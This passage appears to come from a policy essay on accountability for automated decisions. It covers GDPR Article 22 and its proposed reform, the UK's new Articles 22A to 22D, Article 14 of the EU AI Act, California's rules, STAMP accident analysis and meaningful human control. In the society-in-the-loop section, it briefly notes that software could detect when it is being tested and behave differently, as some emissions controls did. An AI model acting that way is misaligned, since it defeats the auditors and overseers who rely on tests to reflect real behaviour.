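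Such an explanation helps people use the other safeguards, because it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it. But the right applies to decisions that fall under Article 22, so a company with a convincing human reviewer may not have to give one. The definition of human involvement therefore affects whether people are entitled to an explanation, as well as whether they can speak to a person.

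### The proposal to relax the contract exception

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22's exception for contracts as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data law. At present, a company's claim that automation was necessary is weaker if a human could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception whether or not a human could have made the decision. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

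Turki reports a study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, working for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the new wording to the Uber deactivations. They concluded that it would strengthen Uber's position, because the company could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if staff could have done the job. The institute has an obvious interest in the question, and a court might still have found for the drivers on other grounds. Even so, the new wording would clearly make it easier for a company to admit that no human had made a decision, instead of pretending that one had.

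The proposal has met resistance. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22. In June 2026, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

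EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only once Parliament has its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text and that Parliament should settle its position in February. Early drafts and committee reports are not binding, so Article 22 keeps its present wording until the Council and Parliament agree on a final law.

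### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a test that European law had left to guidance and the courts. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A bank whose officers follow a credit score nearly every time would have to take that into account, so the British test may produce results similar to the SCHUFA ruling, which does not bind British courts.

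The bigger change is to what happens next. Under the old rule a company needed one of the three exceptions before it could automate a serious decision. Under Article 22B it needs a special justification only for sensitive data, though it also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of pre-approved public-interest purposes. A British bank can otherwise refuse loans automatically if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must:

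- give people information about the decisions it has taken about them,
- let them make representations,
- let them obtain human intervention, and
- let them contest the decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The change gives a bank less reason to use a token reviewer, since full automation is now usually lawful. But a bank can still avoid providing the four safeguards if its human involvement passes as meaningful.

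Other parts of the Act use different tests. The police are exempt from the safeguards when necessary, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, but only if a human reconsiders the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, the rules on automation don't apply to a decision if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. The wording seems to require only the opportunity, even if nobody takes it. The government can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

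For now, the main guidance on what "meaningful" means is the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft published on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had not finalised the text by June. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the draft requires a reviewer with the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Slaughter and May, another law firm, adds that occasional spot checks are not sufficient and that the human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone.

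The ICO's draft also takes the view that the people who build a system do not count as human involvement, because they finish their work before there is any real decision to influence. This is a sensible reading of the test, since somebody designed every system and no decision would otherwise be solely automated. But it means that this part of the law does not address the engineers who set the cut-off for a loan, even though their choice settled thousands of applications in advance.

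Employers seem to misjudge fairly often whether their decisions are solely automated. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about tools that filter CVs or assess candidates. According to Inside Privacy, many said their tools supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved and the software was in effect rejecting people. The ICO concluded that many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions and would need more safeguards than they had.

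The employers volunteered, and the published finding is "many" rather than a percentage, so it would be unwise to generalise to all recruitment. The result is still worrying because each employer decides for itself, at least at first, whether its reviewers are doing enough to keep it outside the rules. A rejected candidate is unlikely to find out if the employer got this wrong.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

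The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from the system and not from the individual decision. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, a category that includes software for scoring creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits. The rules apply even if a person makes the final decision, so a bank can't escape them by adding a loan officer. (There is an exemption for minor uses, such as software that only does preparatory work for a human assessment, but systems that profile people can't use it.)

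The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. To do this, the provider has to build in oversight measures where technically feasible and identify others for the deployer to carry out. Someone overseeing a credit-scoring system, for example, must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its scores correctly, and disregard or reverse them. They must also be able to halt the system safely, using a stop button or something similar.

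Article 14 requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. Statutes rarely name a psychological weakness in their own safeguards. But the duty covers only awareness, which does not necessarily help people resist the bias. A provider could apparently comply with a good warning in the manual and some training material, without testing whether either helps overseers catch more errors.

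For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them in that work. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight, the Act covers adequate understanding and the power to intervene quite well, but it covers self-control and intentions much less. Neither article limits how many cases an overseer handles in an hour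 or forbids managers from rewarding speed, though a regulator could perhaps treat an impossible workload as a failure to provide support.

Under Article 86 of the Act, someone whom a decision seriously and adversely affects can also ask the deployer to explain what part the high-risk system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even when a human is involved, so the bank must explain the decision even if its loan officer thought hard about the case. That closes some of the gap that the word "solely" leaves in the GDPR.

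The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendments on 29 June, and the new dates became law in July. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

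### Why Article 14 does not reach cars directly

Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI, does not apply to a car that steers itself, so the driver is not an overseer in the Article's sense. The Act classifies AI safety components in vehicles as high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the older EU safety laws listed in Section B of Annex I from nearly all of the Act's requirements. Those laws include the two main regulations on type approval, the procedure by which an authority certifies a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it.

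The AI Act amends those regulations instead of imposing direct duties. When the Commission adopts new technical rules under them for AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A carmaker therefore has no duty under Article 14 itself to help drivers resist automation bias. It may have a similar duty under the vehicle rules, depending on what the Commission puts in them, and the Commission has considerable discretion because it must only take the requirements "into account". The same is true for makers of aircraft and trains.

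There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because specialised authorities already test vehicles in detail, and a second set of approvals might add more cost than safety. The result is still strange, because Article 14 would fit a driver watching a Level 2 system better than almost anyone. That driver has to supervise continually and may have a second or two to intervene. Yet the driver's duties and the responsibility for a crash depend mostly on vehicle standards and national road traffic law.

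### California's definition

California has tried to define human involvement more precisely than Europe or Britain. The California Privacy Protection Agency finished its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and they define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

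A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Someone who routinely confirms outputs without analysing them would not count as involved, whatever their job description says.

These requirements closely match what Green found in the guidance on "meaningful" oversight: reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Green objected that none of those policies defined the term, which California has now more or less done. California's definition does not address Green's other objection, that people who meet such requirements still tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. A reviewer can therefore satisfy the definition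 without improving the decisions.

The agency also narrowed the rules before adopting them. An earlier draft would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score the reviewer treats as a primary factor. That would have come close to the SCHUFA ruling. The final rules don't cover a refusal based mainly on a score, as long as a qualified person has really analysed the case.

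A loan officer may understand the credit score, read each file properly, and have the power to lend, yet still agree with the score 98 times in 100. In California, the bank's decision would probably count as human, because the test examines the officer's conduct. In Britain, the bank would have to consider how far profiling had determined the result, and could conclude either way. In the EU, the credit agency has probably made an automated decision, even though the officer did nothing wrong, because the bank draws strongly on the agency's score.

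It is debatable which test is better. An officer who usually agrees with the score may have stopped thinking, or the score may be good. A regulator can't distinguish these cases with the European test, but can at least count how often the officer agrees. To apply the California test, someone has to find out what the officer was thinking, or infer it from how long the file stayed open.

When the California rules apply, consumers get notice before an automated decision, information about its logic on request, and in many cases a right to opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output and has the authority to overturn the decision.

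### Trigger, safeguard or accountable person

Under the GDPR, the British articles and the California rules, the special duties on automated decisions apply only if no person is sufficiently involved. This gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, and the ICO's findings on employers suggest that some believe their own exaggerations. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem because a high-risk system remains high-risk however many people supervise it.

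Human involvement is also a safeguard, either after a decision, when a customer asks for intervention or appeals, or during it, as under Article 14 of the AI Act. The first kind depends on the person affected, so a loan applicant in London has to notice the refusal, suspect the software and complain. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to protect everyone, including people who would never have complained, although checking every case is also more likely to become routine.

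These laws rarely make the human reviewer accountable. The GDPR and the British Act place their duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The AI Act places them on the provider and the deployer, who can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. A bank that gave its loan officer ten seconds for each file can't defend itself before the regulator by saying the officer was careless. The judge in *Loomis* is the exception, because judges had to give reasons and face appeals long before they were given risk scores.

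On paper, this is closer to systemic accountability than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. But Green warns that oversight rules let agencies and software vendors shift blame onto front-line staff, and these laws do little to prevent it. They regulate the bank's duties to the applicant and the regulator, so if a wrongful refusal is reported in the press, the bank can still pay the fine and dismiss the officer who signed the letter.

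## The case for systemic accountability

Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green recounts that all three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had followed up on the match. So did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. The officers probably deserved some blame, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had chosen to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, even though the technology was known to perform badly on Black faces.

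Supporters of systemic accountability would start an inquiry with those leaders and the vendors. They claim that earlier choices about a system's purpose, data, interface, staffing and legal limits largely determine what it does to people. An inquiry that stops at the last person in the process therefore misses most of the causes and most of the people who could prevent a repeat. A more careful detective might have avoided this arrest, but the system would have gone on producing false matches for other detectives.

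The threshold for automatic emergency braking is one such choice. In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) describe a related choice, between speed and accuracy, in automated cars that combine data from many sensors. One camera may detect a pedestrian who is not yet in another's view, and the car may not have time to reconcile their data. They want regulators to be able to examine how engineers settle this trade-off, partly so that investigators can distinguish an inaccuracy the manufacturer had accepted from a software bug or a broken sensor.

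Having a person at the end of the process also lets an organisation take credit for its software and disown the mistakes. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers would get. When the public raised concerns, the service described the same algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green thinks operators should still bear some accountability, but how much should depend on whether the agency ought to have used the algorithm at all and whether anyone could reasonably have supervised it.

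### Many hands and other barriers

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. Thompson disliked the usual answers to it because blaming whoever is at the top can punish a minister who knew nothing, and blaming everyone treats a clerk who objected the same as a colleague who insisted. Thompson preferred to ask what each person had contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. The aim was to keep individuals responsible, although the phrase has since become shorthand for the worry that responsibility disappears when many people share it.

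Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains that someone is blameworthy only if they caused a harm and were at fault, and that each barrier makes this harder to establish or act on.

Four barriers make it hard to hold people accountable for harm caused by software. The first is that many people contribute to a system, which obscures who caused the harm. The second is treating bugs as inevitable. If all software has errors, nobody asks whether a competent team would have caught this one. The makers of a trained model can similarly point out that every model has an error rate, but somebody decided that this rate was acceptable. The third is blaming the computer, which diverts attention from the people who should answer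 for the harm. The fourth is that a company can claim property rights in its software while its licence terms deny responsibility for anything the software does.

Cooper and colleagues combine this moral account with Bovens's scheme of actors and forums. Someone to blame for a harm should almost always have to account for it, and the person harmed should almost always be entitled to demand that they do. The actors can also include people who did nothing wrong but can explain what happened. This widens an inquiry beyond the last operator but doesn't identify where investigators should look.

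### STAMP: safety as a control problem

In 2004 Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who had investigated the Therac-25 radiation accidents with Clark Turner, published STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models treat an accident as a chain of failures, which tends to lead back to the operator, whose action came last. Leveson pointed out that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in ways nobody planned for. STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem. A system's designers and managers have to keep its behaviour within limits, called safety constraints, and an accident means that their control was inadequate.

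A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It sends control actions down to whatever it controls and gets feedback in return. It also has a process model, meaning its picture of what state things are in. Control can fail in four ways:

- the controller doesn't take an action that safety requires,
- it takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances,
- it acts too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
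- it stops too soon or carries on for too long.

Controllers form a hierarchy. Lawmakers pass statutes and get feedback through hearings and official reports. Regulators issue standards and approvals, and receive incident reports. Company managers set budgets, policies and staffing, and receive audits and complaints from below. Designers and operators are on separate branches but need to exchange information, since operators discover problems that designers didn't foresee. At the bottom, an operator or a computer controls the physical process.

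To investigate an accident, an analyst first identifies the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure as it really was. For each controller, the analyst establishes its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, and the model of the situation it acted on. The analyst also asks why its behaviour seemed reasonable given its information and the pressures on it. Finally, the analyst looks for weaknesses that run across levels, such as reports that never reached anyone who could act on them.

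The Therac-25 is a good test case for this. Its X-ray mode fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target, so one constraint was that the strong beam must never fire without the target in place. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it. The software registered only part of the correction and fired the strong beam with no target in place. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

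Continuing treatment was an unsafe control action, but the operator's process model was based on a display that showed an underdose. Similar messages appeared often and usually meant nothing serious. The treatment room camera was also unplugged, and Computing Cases' *Therac-25* notes that an operator without a picture can't see that a patient is in trouble.

The hospital was responsible for the camera and for deciding when to stop using the machine. It stopped, but resumed treatment after the manufacturer's engineers failed to reproduce the fault and said an overdose was impossible. Another patient received an overdose three weeks after the first.

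The Therac-25's manufacturer had removed hardware safeguards that protected patients in an earlier model, and relied on software instead. The US Food and Drug Administration depended on manufacturers to report accidents because hospitals had no duty to do so. The agency later restructured its reporting requirements, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *therac 25*.

Dismissing the operator would have fixed none of this, and it would have removed one of the two people who found the fault. The operator and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, kept retyping the same correction until they learned that the message appeared when they typed quickly enough.

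Researchers have since used STAMP on many other accidents, including the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. STAMP's main limitation for accountability is that Leveson designed it to prevent accidents and deliberately avoided assigning blame. A court or regulator can use an analysis to decide whom to question and about what, but someone still has to judge the answers. Analysts also have to decide how far up the hierarchy to go, and they may reasonably draw different diagrams.

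### Records a reviewer can use

An analyst can reconstruct what a controller believed only if there is some evidence of it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes that organisations keep such evidence as they go along, so that others can review the whole process behind a decision. The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally considers whether the body reached it properly, rather than whether it was right. For example, the court may check that the body considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Judges can often do this without understanding how a model works internally, by looking at which factors its designers chose, what data they trained it on, what information about the person was entered, and how far an official relied on the output.

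The framework divides the process into four stages and twelve steps. Commissioning consists of procurement, defining the problem and assessing the likely impact. The records include the organisation's reasons for wanting the system, what it replaced, and what the supplier promised.

Developers should record their choices at every stage of model building, from collecting and preparing data to training and testing. The record should include where the data came from, which options they rejected, and which proxies they used, such as school grades for a student's success. It should also include how they defined fairness. When critics called the COMPAS reoffending tool racially biased, its developers defended it using a different definition, and no tool could satisfy both. A record can't settle that dispute, but it does show that someone chose a definition.

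The decision-making stage covers deployment, use and consequences. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records show what staff actually do, because it often differs from the manual. The fourth stage, investigation, covers audits and disclosures, including what the organisation released and to whom.

The information an organisation records should be accurate, proportionate, relevant to whoever will have to answer for the decision, and comprehensible to the forum that will read it. Recording everything would be a mistake, because it would take vast amounts of storage, put personal data at risk and overwhelm the reviewer. Choosing what to record is sensible but demanding, since the organisation has to guess years ahead who will be asking for it.

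Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems about record-keeping in practice. Eighty-seven said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was for the better. But 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit.

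The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and mostly had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Even so, few of their organisations' records seem to have reached an outside forum. While 74 said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve performance, only 11 had ever had a query or challenge about them from outside.

### When the model belongs to someone else

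Record-keeping is easiest when one organisation builds and uses the system, but many now rent AI from other companies. Some software that universities use to watch students during online exams, for example, has repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. If that service works badly on some faces, every university using the software has the same problem, perhaps without knowing its source.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see of the chain. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. Assessing a model's risks requires knowing how it was trained, which its customers don't know, and how it is used, which its maker knows only in part. As a result, there may be nobody in the chain who can assess the risks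 properly.

Contracts make this worse. Small customers depend heavily on large providers, which hardly depend on any one customer and can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms. Providers disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services and often describe themselves as mere data processors, which leaves customers with most of the duties under data protection law. This is a stronger form of Nissenbaum's fourth barrier. A software company in 1996 lost much of its practical control once it sold a disk, but a cloud provider can change or withdraw the model at any time and still deny liability for it.

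Companies steer language models with system prompts, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each firm in a chain can add its own instructions but see only those. The model's behaviour then depends on the combined instructions, which perhaps no single firm has read in full.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh do not treat everyone in the chain as equally responsible, because some suppliers provide only background services that barely affect the outcome. They think the most urgent attention should go to the few companies on which many others depend, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to what each actor contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the user's own obligations. These are good criteria, but they are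 hard to apply when a risk arises only from the way two companies' products interact. Regulators also need to know who supplies whom, and the evidence on that is still underdeveloped, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

The EU's AI Act deals with part of the problem. If a customer puts a general system to a high-risk use, the customer takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary information. But the original provider is excused from this if it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one, so a line in the terms of service could leave the customer responsible for training it never saw.

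### Approval before adoption

Records and supply-chain duties mostly help after something has gone wrong. Green wants a two-stage process that holds government agencies accountable for an algorithm before they use it.

In the first, the agency must explain in writing why it should use the algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software is, and Green would include police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, software can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

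The agency also has to test the person and the software together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. Unless the agency can show that its staff can supervise the algorithm, it can't use their supervision to justify adopting it.

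In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required a similar process for surveillance technology since it passed an ordinance in 2018. A city department must publish a report on the technology's proposed uses and effects, discuss it at an open meeting and get the City Council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests adapting the procedure for new regulations, in which the agency must invite public comments and respond to them.

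Green's case for this rests on more than people being poor supervisors. A flawless reviewer could correct every false match in a facial recognition system, but that would make the surveillance more effective, and some people object to being watched at all. Only an earlier decision about whether to have the system can address that objection. The proposal covers only governments, though, and a private bank has no equivalent of a city council that it must convince.

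### Society in the loop

Even a well-run approval process has to deal with people who want different things. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, compares an airline pilot with the software that controls millions of self-driving cars. A pilot supervising an autopilot shares the goal of landing safely with everyone on board. The interests of passengers and pedestrians can conflict, because a car can sometimes protect one by putting the other at risk. Rahwan argues that a human supervisor is then not enough, and that society must also agree on how to trade off values such as security and privacy and how to distribute benefits and burdens among groups.

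Suppose a car can respond to an emergency in two ways. One gives a pedestrian a 10% chance of dying and the passenger a 1% chance, and the other gives each of them a 6% chance. The first has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.11 against 0.12, but the second reduces the highest risk that either person faces. Rahwan describes a proposal by Derek Leben to program cars to minimise that highest risk, on the grounds that rational people would choose this rule if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Someone who wants to minimise deaths would disagree, and better engineering can't settle the argument.

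Rahwan suggests several ways to find out what people want, including voting methods and large surveys. Rahwan helped to build one online survey that had collected over 30 million decisions about dilemmas for automated cars by 2017. Auditors could then observe the software's behaviour to check whether it is consistent with the agreed values, since they could learn little from source code about what a trained system will do. They would also need to observe it on real roads, because software could detect a test and behave differently, as some cars' emissions controls have.

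Surveys are a weak substitute for bargaining. Someone who clicks through dilemmas online doesn't have to give anything up or persuade anyone, and the pedestrians most at risk may never take part. Rahwan accepts much of the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that the public cannot be well informed about every policy, but replies that experts can't dictate a society's values. That seems right, though it leaves open who would speak for each group, and what happens if they fail to agree.

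### A loan-scoring tool from a vendor

In an invented case, a bank in an EU country buys a loan-scoring tool from a vendor, which trained it mostly on data from salaried people in large cities. A hotel worker who earns well from April to October and nothing in winter applies for a car loan. The tool lowers the score for months without income and gives her 41 points, below the bank's cut-off of 50. The loan officer, who has six minutes for the file and sees the score but not the reasons for it, turns her down.

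| Layer | Who decides what | Record | Forum that can question it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The vendor chooses the past borrowers and how to treat gaps in income | Sources of the data, options rejected, error rates by type of worker | The AI regulator; the bank, if its contract allows audits |
| Design | The vendor decides what the officer sees on the screen | Design documents and tests with users | The same |
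| Deployment | The bank's credit committee picks the tool and the cut-off | Minutes, impact assessment, results of a trial | The bank's board and the financial regulator |
| Deployment | Branch managers set the workload and the rules for overriding a score | Staffing plans, targets, log of overrides | Internal auditors and the financial regulator |
| Deployment | The loan officer decides this application | What the officer saw, did and gave as a reason | The officer's manager, an ombudsman or a court |
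| Social setting | Lawmakers decide what data lenders may use and what refused applicants can demand | Debates, consultations, complaint statistics | Voters, the press and, on some points, the courts |

It is fair to ask whether the officer read the file, noticed that the gaps came every winter, and asked the applicant about them. It is also fair to ask why the officer didn't override the tool, if the bank allowed it. A good officer may be able to handle all this well in six minutes. But the officer can't explain why the tool penalises seasonal work, and didn't choose the cut-off or the time allowed.

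The officer may not know there is a pattern. Suppose the tool wrongly turns down 120 seasonal workers a year, spread evenly among the bank's 20 loan officers. Each officer sees six of them, about one every two months. A very careful officer might catch all six errors, but that would still leave 114 people without loans. The vendor could help nearly all 120 by changing how the tool treats winter gaps, and the bank could do much the same by sending these files to a specialist.

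The table also shows a weakness in the systemic approach. No forum can question every row, so each may conclude that the real mistake happened elsewhere. The only forums the hotel worker can easily reach are the ombudsman and the courts, where she can complain about the officer's decision.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Record-keeping, audits and experiments cost money. A large bank can absorb this more easily than a small one, which may give up on the tool or buy the one with the most impressive paperwork. Supporters reply that the effort should match the stakes. Green's procedure is for high-stakes decisions, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh want targeted rather than complete records. Most organisations that Chappidi and colleagues surveyed already kept records for their own purposes, so some of the expense is not new. But a log designed to improve performance may lack information a regulator needs,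 such as the options that developers rejected.

Vendors object that disclosure would give away trade secrets, but secrecy can harm the people subject to automated decisions. In Australia, one applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy because a third party owned the software. Disclosing sensitive material only to a regulator or court, as the EU's highest court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, would partly address the vendors' objection. A buyer can also insist on the right to audit its supplier. A government department may have the bargaining power to get that right, but a small bank renting a model from a large cloud company probably doesn't, so legislators would have to impose a duty on the provider to allow audits. Green goes further and considers access to source code, training data and the development process necessary for trusting an algorithm,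 so an agency that followed this advice would have to reject some vendors.

Public approval is slow, and delay does harm if the new tool is better than the officials it would help. This is a serious drawback, especially for anyone who shares Huq's view that a well-calibrated machine may make fewer errors than a human reviewer. But deploying a tool quickly can also do harm. A trial of Michigan's MIDAS system on a few hundred old cases would probably have revealed its false accusations before anyone lost wages.

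Vendors revise their models often, so the version a council approved in March may have been replaced by June. Requiring approval for every change would delay fixes, while approving the tool only once would let the vendor replace it with something quite different. A council could instead approve limits, such as a maximum error rate for each group of applicants, and review the tool again when a new version exceeds them. Someone independent would have to keep measuring the errors, and would need access to the vendor's model each time it changed.

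## Positions between the two models

The loan officer in the hypothetical case could account for one refusal, but the people who could have explained the pattern never met the applicant. Two positions keep individuals answerable without treating the last person in the process as if they had acted alone. Philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology, ask whether a system is under "meaningful human control", which designers as well as users can exercise. Crootof and colleagues take the second position, that regulators should set standards for the human and the machine together.

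### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that humans should keep such control, but policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may have no influence over the part of the process that matters most, or may only press a button whenever a light comes on.

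Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them going into the street to help an injured person lacks this responsiveness, since they recognise a strong reason to help but can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machines people act through as part of the mechanism, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

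The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Researchers found that one image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It sorted the photographs correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The test is therefore whether the system would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if the facts or the reasons had been different.

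The reasons a system tracks can belong to someone other than its operator. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who wants to ignore a stop sign to get home sooner. A car that stops anyway is tracking the reasons of the people who make traffic law. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable.

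The tracing condition requires at least one person, in the system's design or its use, who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers already apply tracing to drunk drivers, who may be incapable of driving safely when they crash but are responsible because they chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility to other people as well as to earlier moments. For example, a pilot has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them has made it impossible for the pilot to avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to that person.

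The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but none of them meets the condition individually, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

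### An owner who trusts the car too far

The same thing can happen with an ordinary car. Suppose a nurse buys a Level 2 car after seeing advertisements in which drivers rest their hands in their laps. The manual requires the driver to watch the road at all times, but the car steers and brakes without error on her commute for six months, and she starts answering messages on the way. One evening a broken-down lorry is blocking her lane. The software fails to recognise it as an obstacle and gives no warning, and the car drives into it.

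To apply the tracking condition, an investigator first has to decide whose reasons matter. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, sorts reasons into moral ones such as obeying the rules, strategic ones such as going home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. The car had served the nurse's wish to get home, but it didn't brake when she, the manufacturer and the legislature all had an overwhelming reason for it to do so. Tracking therefore failed, even if the software worked exactly as its engineers designed it.

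The investigator then looks for someone who satisfies the tracing condition. The nurse probably knows she is legally the driver, so she meets the requirement about responsibility, but she doesn't meet the one about understanding because she believes the car can see whatever she can. Even reading the manual might not have given her the understanding she needed. Calvert and colleagues think understanding includes knowing how to use the system properly, and they doubt that drivers can judge their own ability to react after monitoring for a long time.

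The engineers who wrote the software may know that it sometimes misses stationary vehicles. If, based on the manual, they consider a crash to be the driver's problem, they fail the requirement that the nurse meets. Nobody then satisfies the tracing condition, although everyone can point to somebody else who seems to. But if a safety manager at the company knows about both the weakness and the way owners come to trust the car, and accepts that she will have to answer for the consequences, responsibility traces to her. The car was still not under meaningful human control, because it failed the tracking condition and both conditions are necessary.

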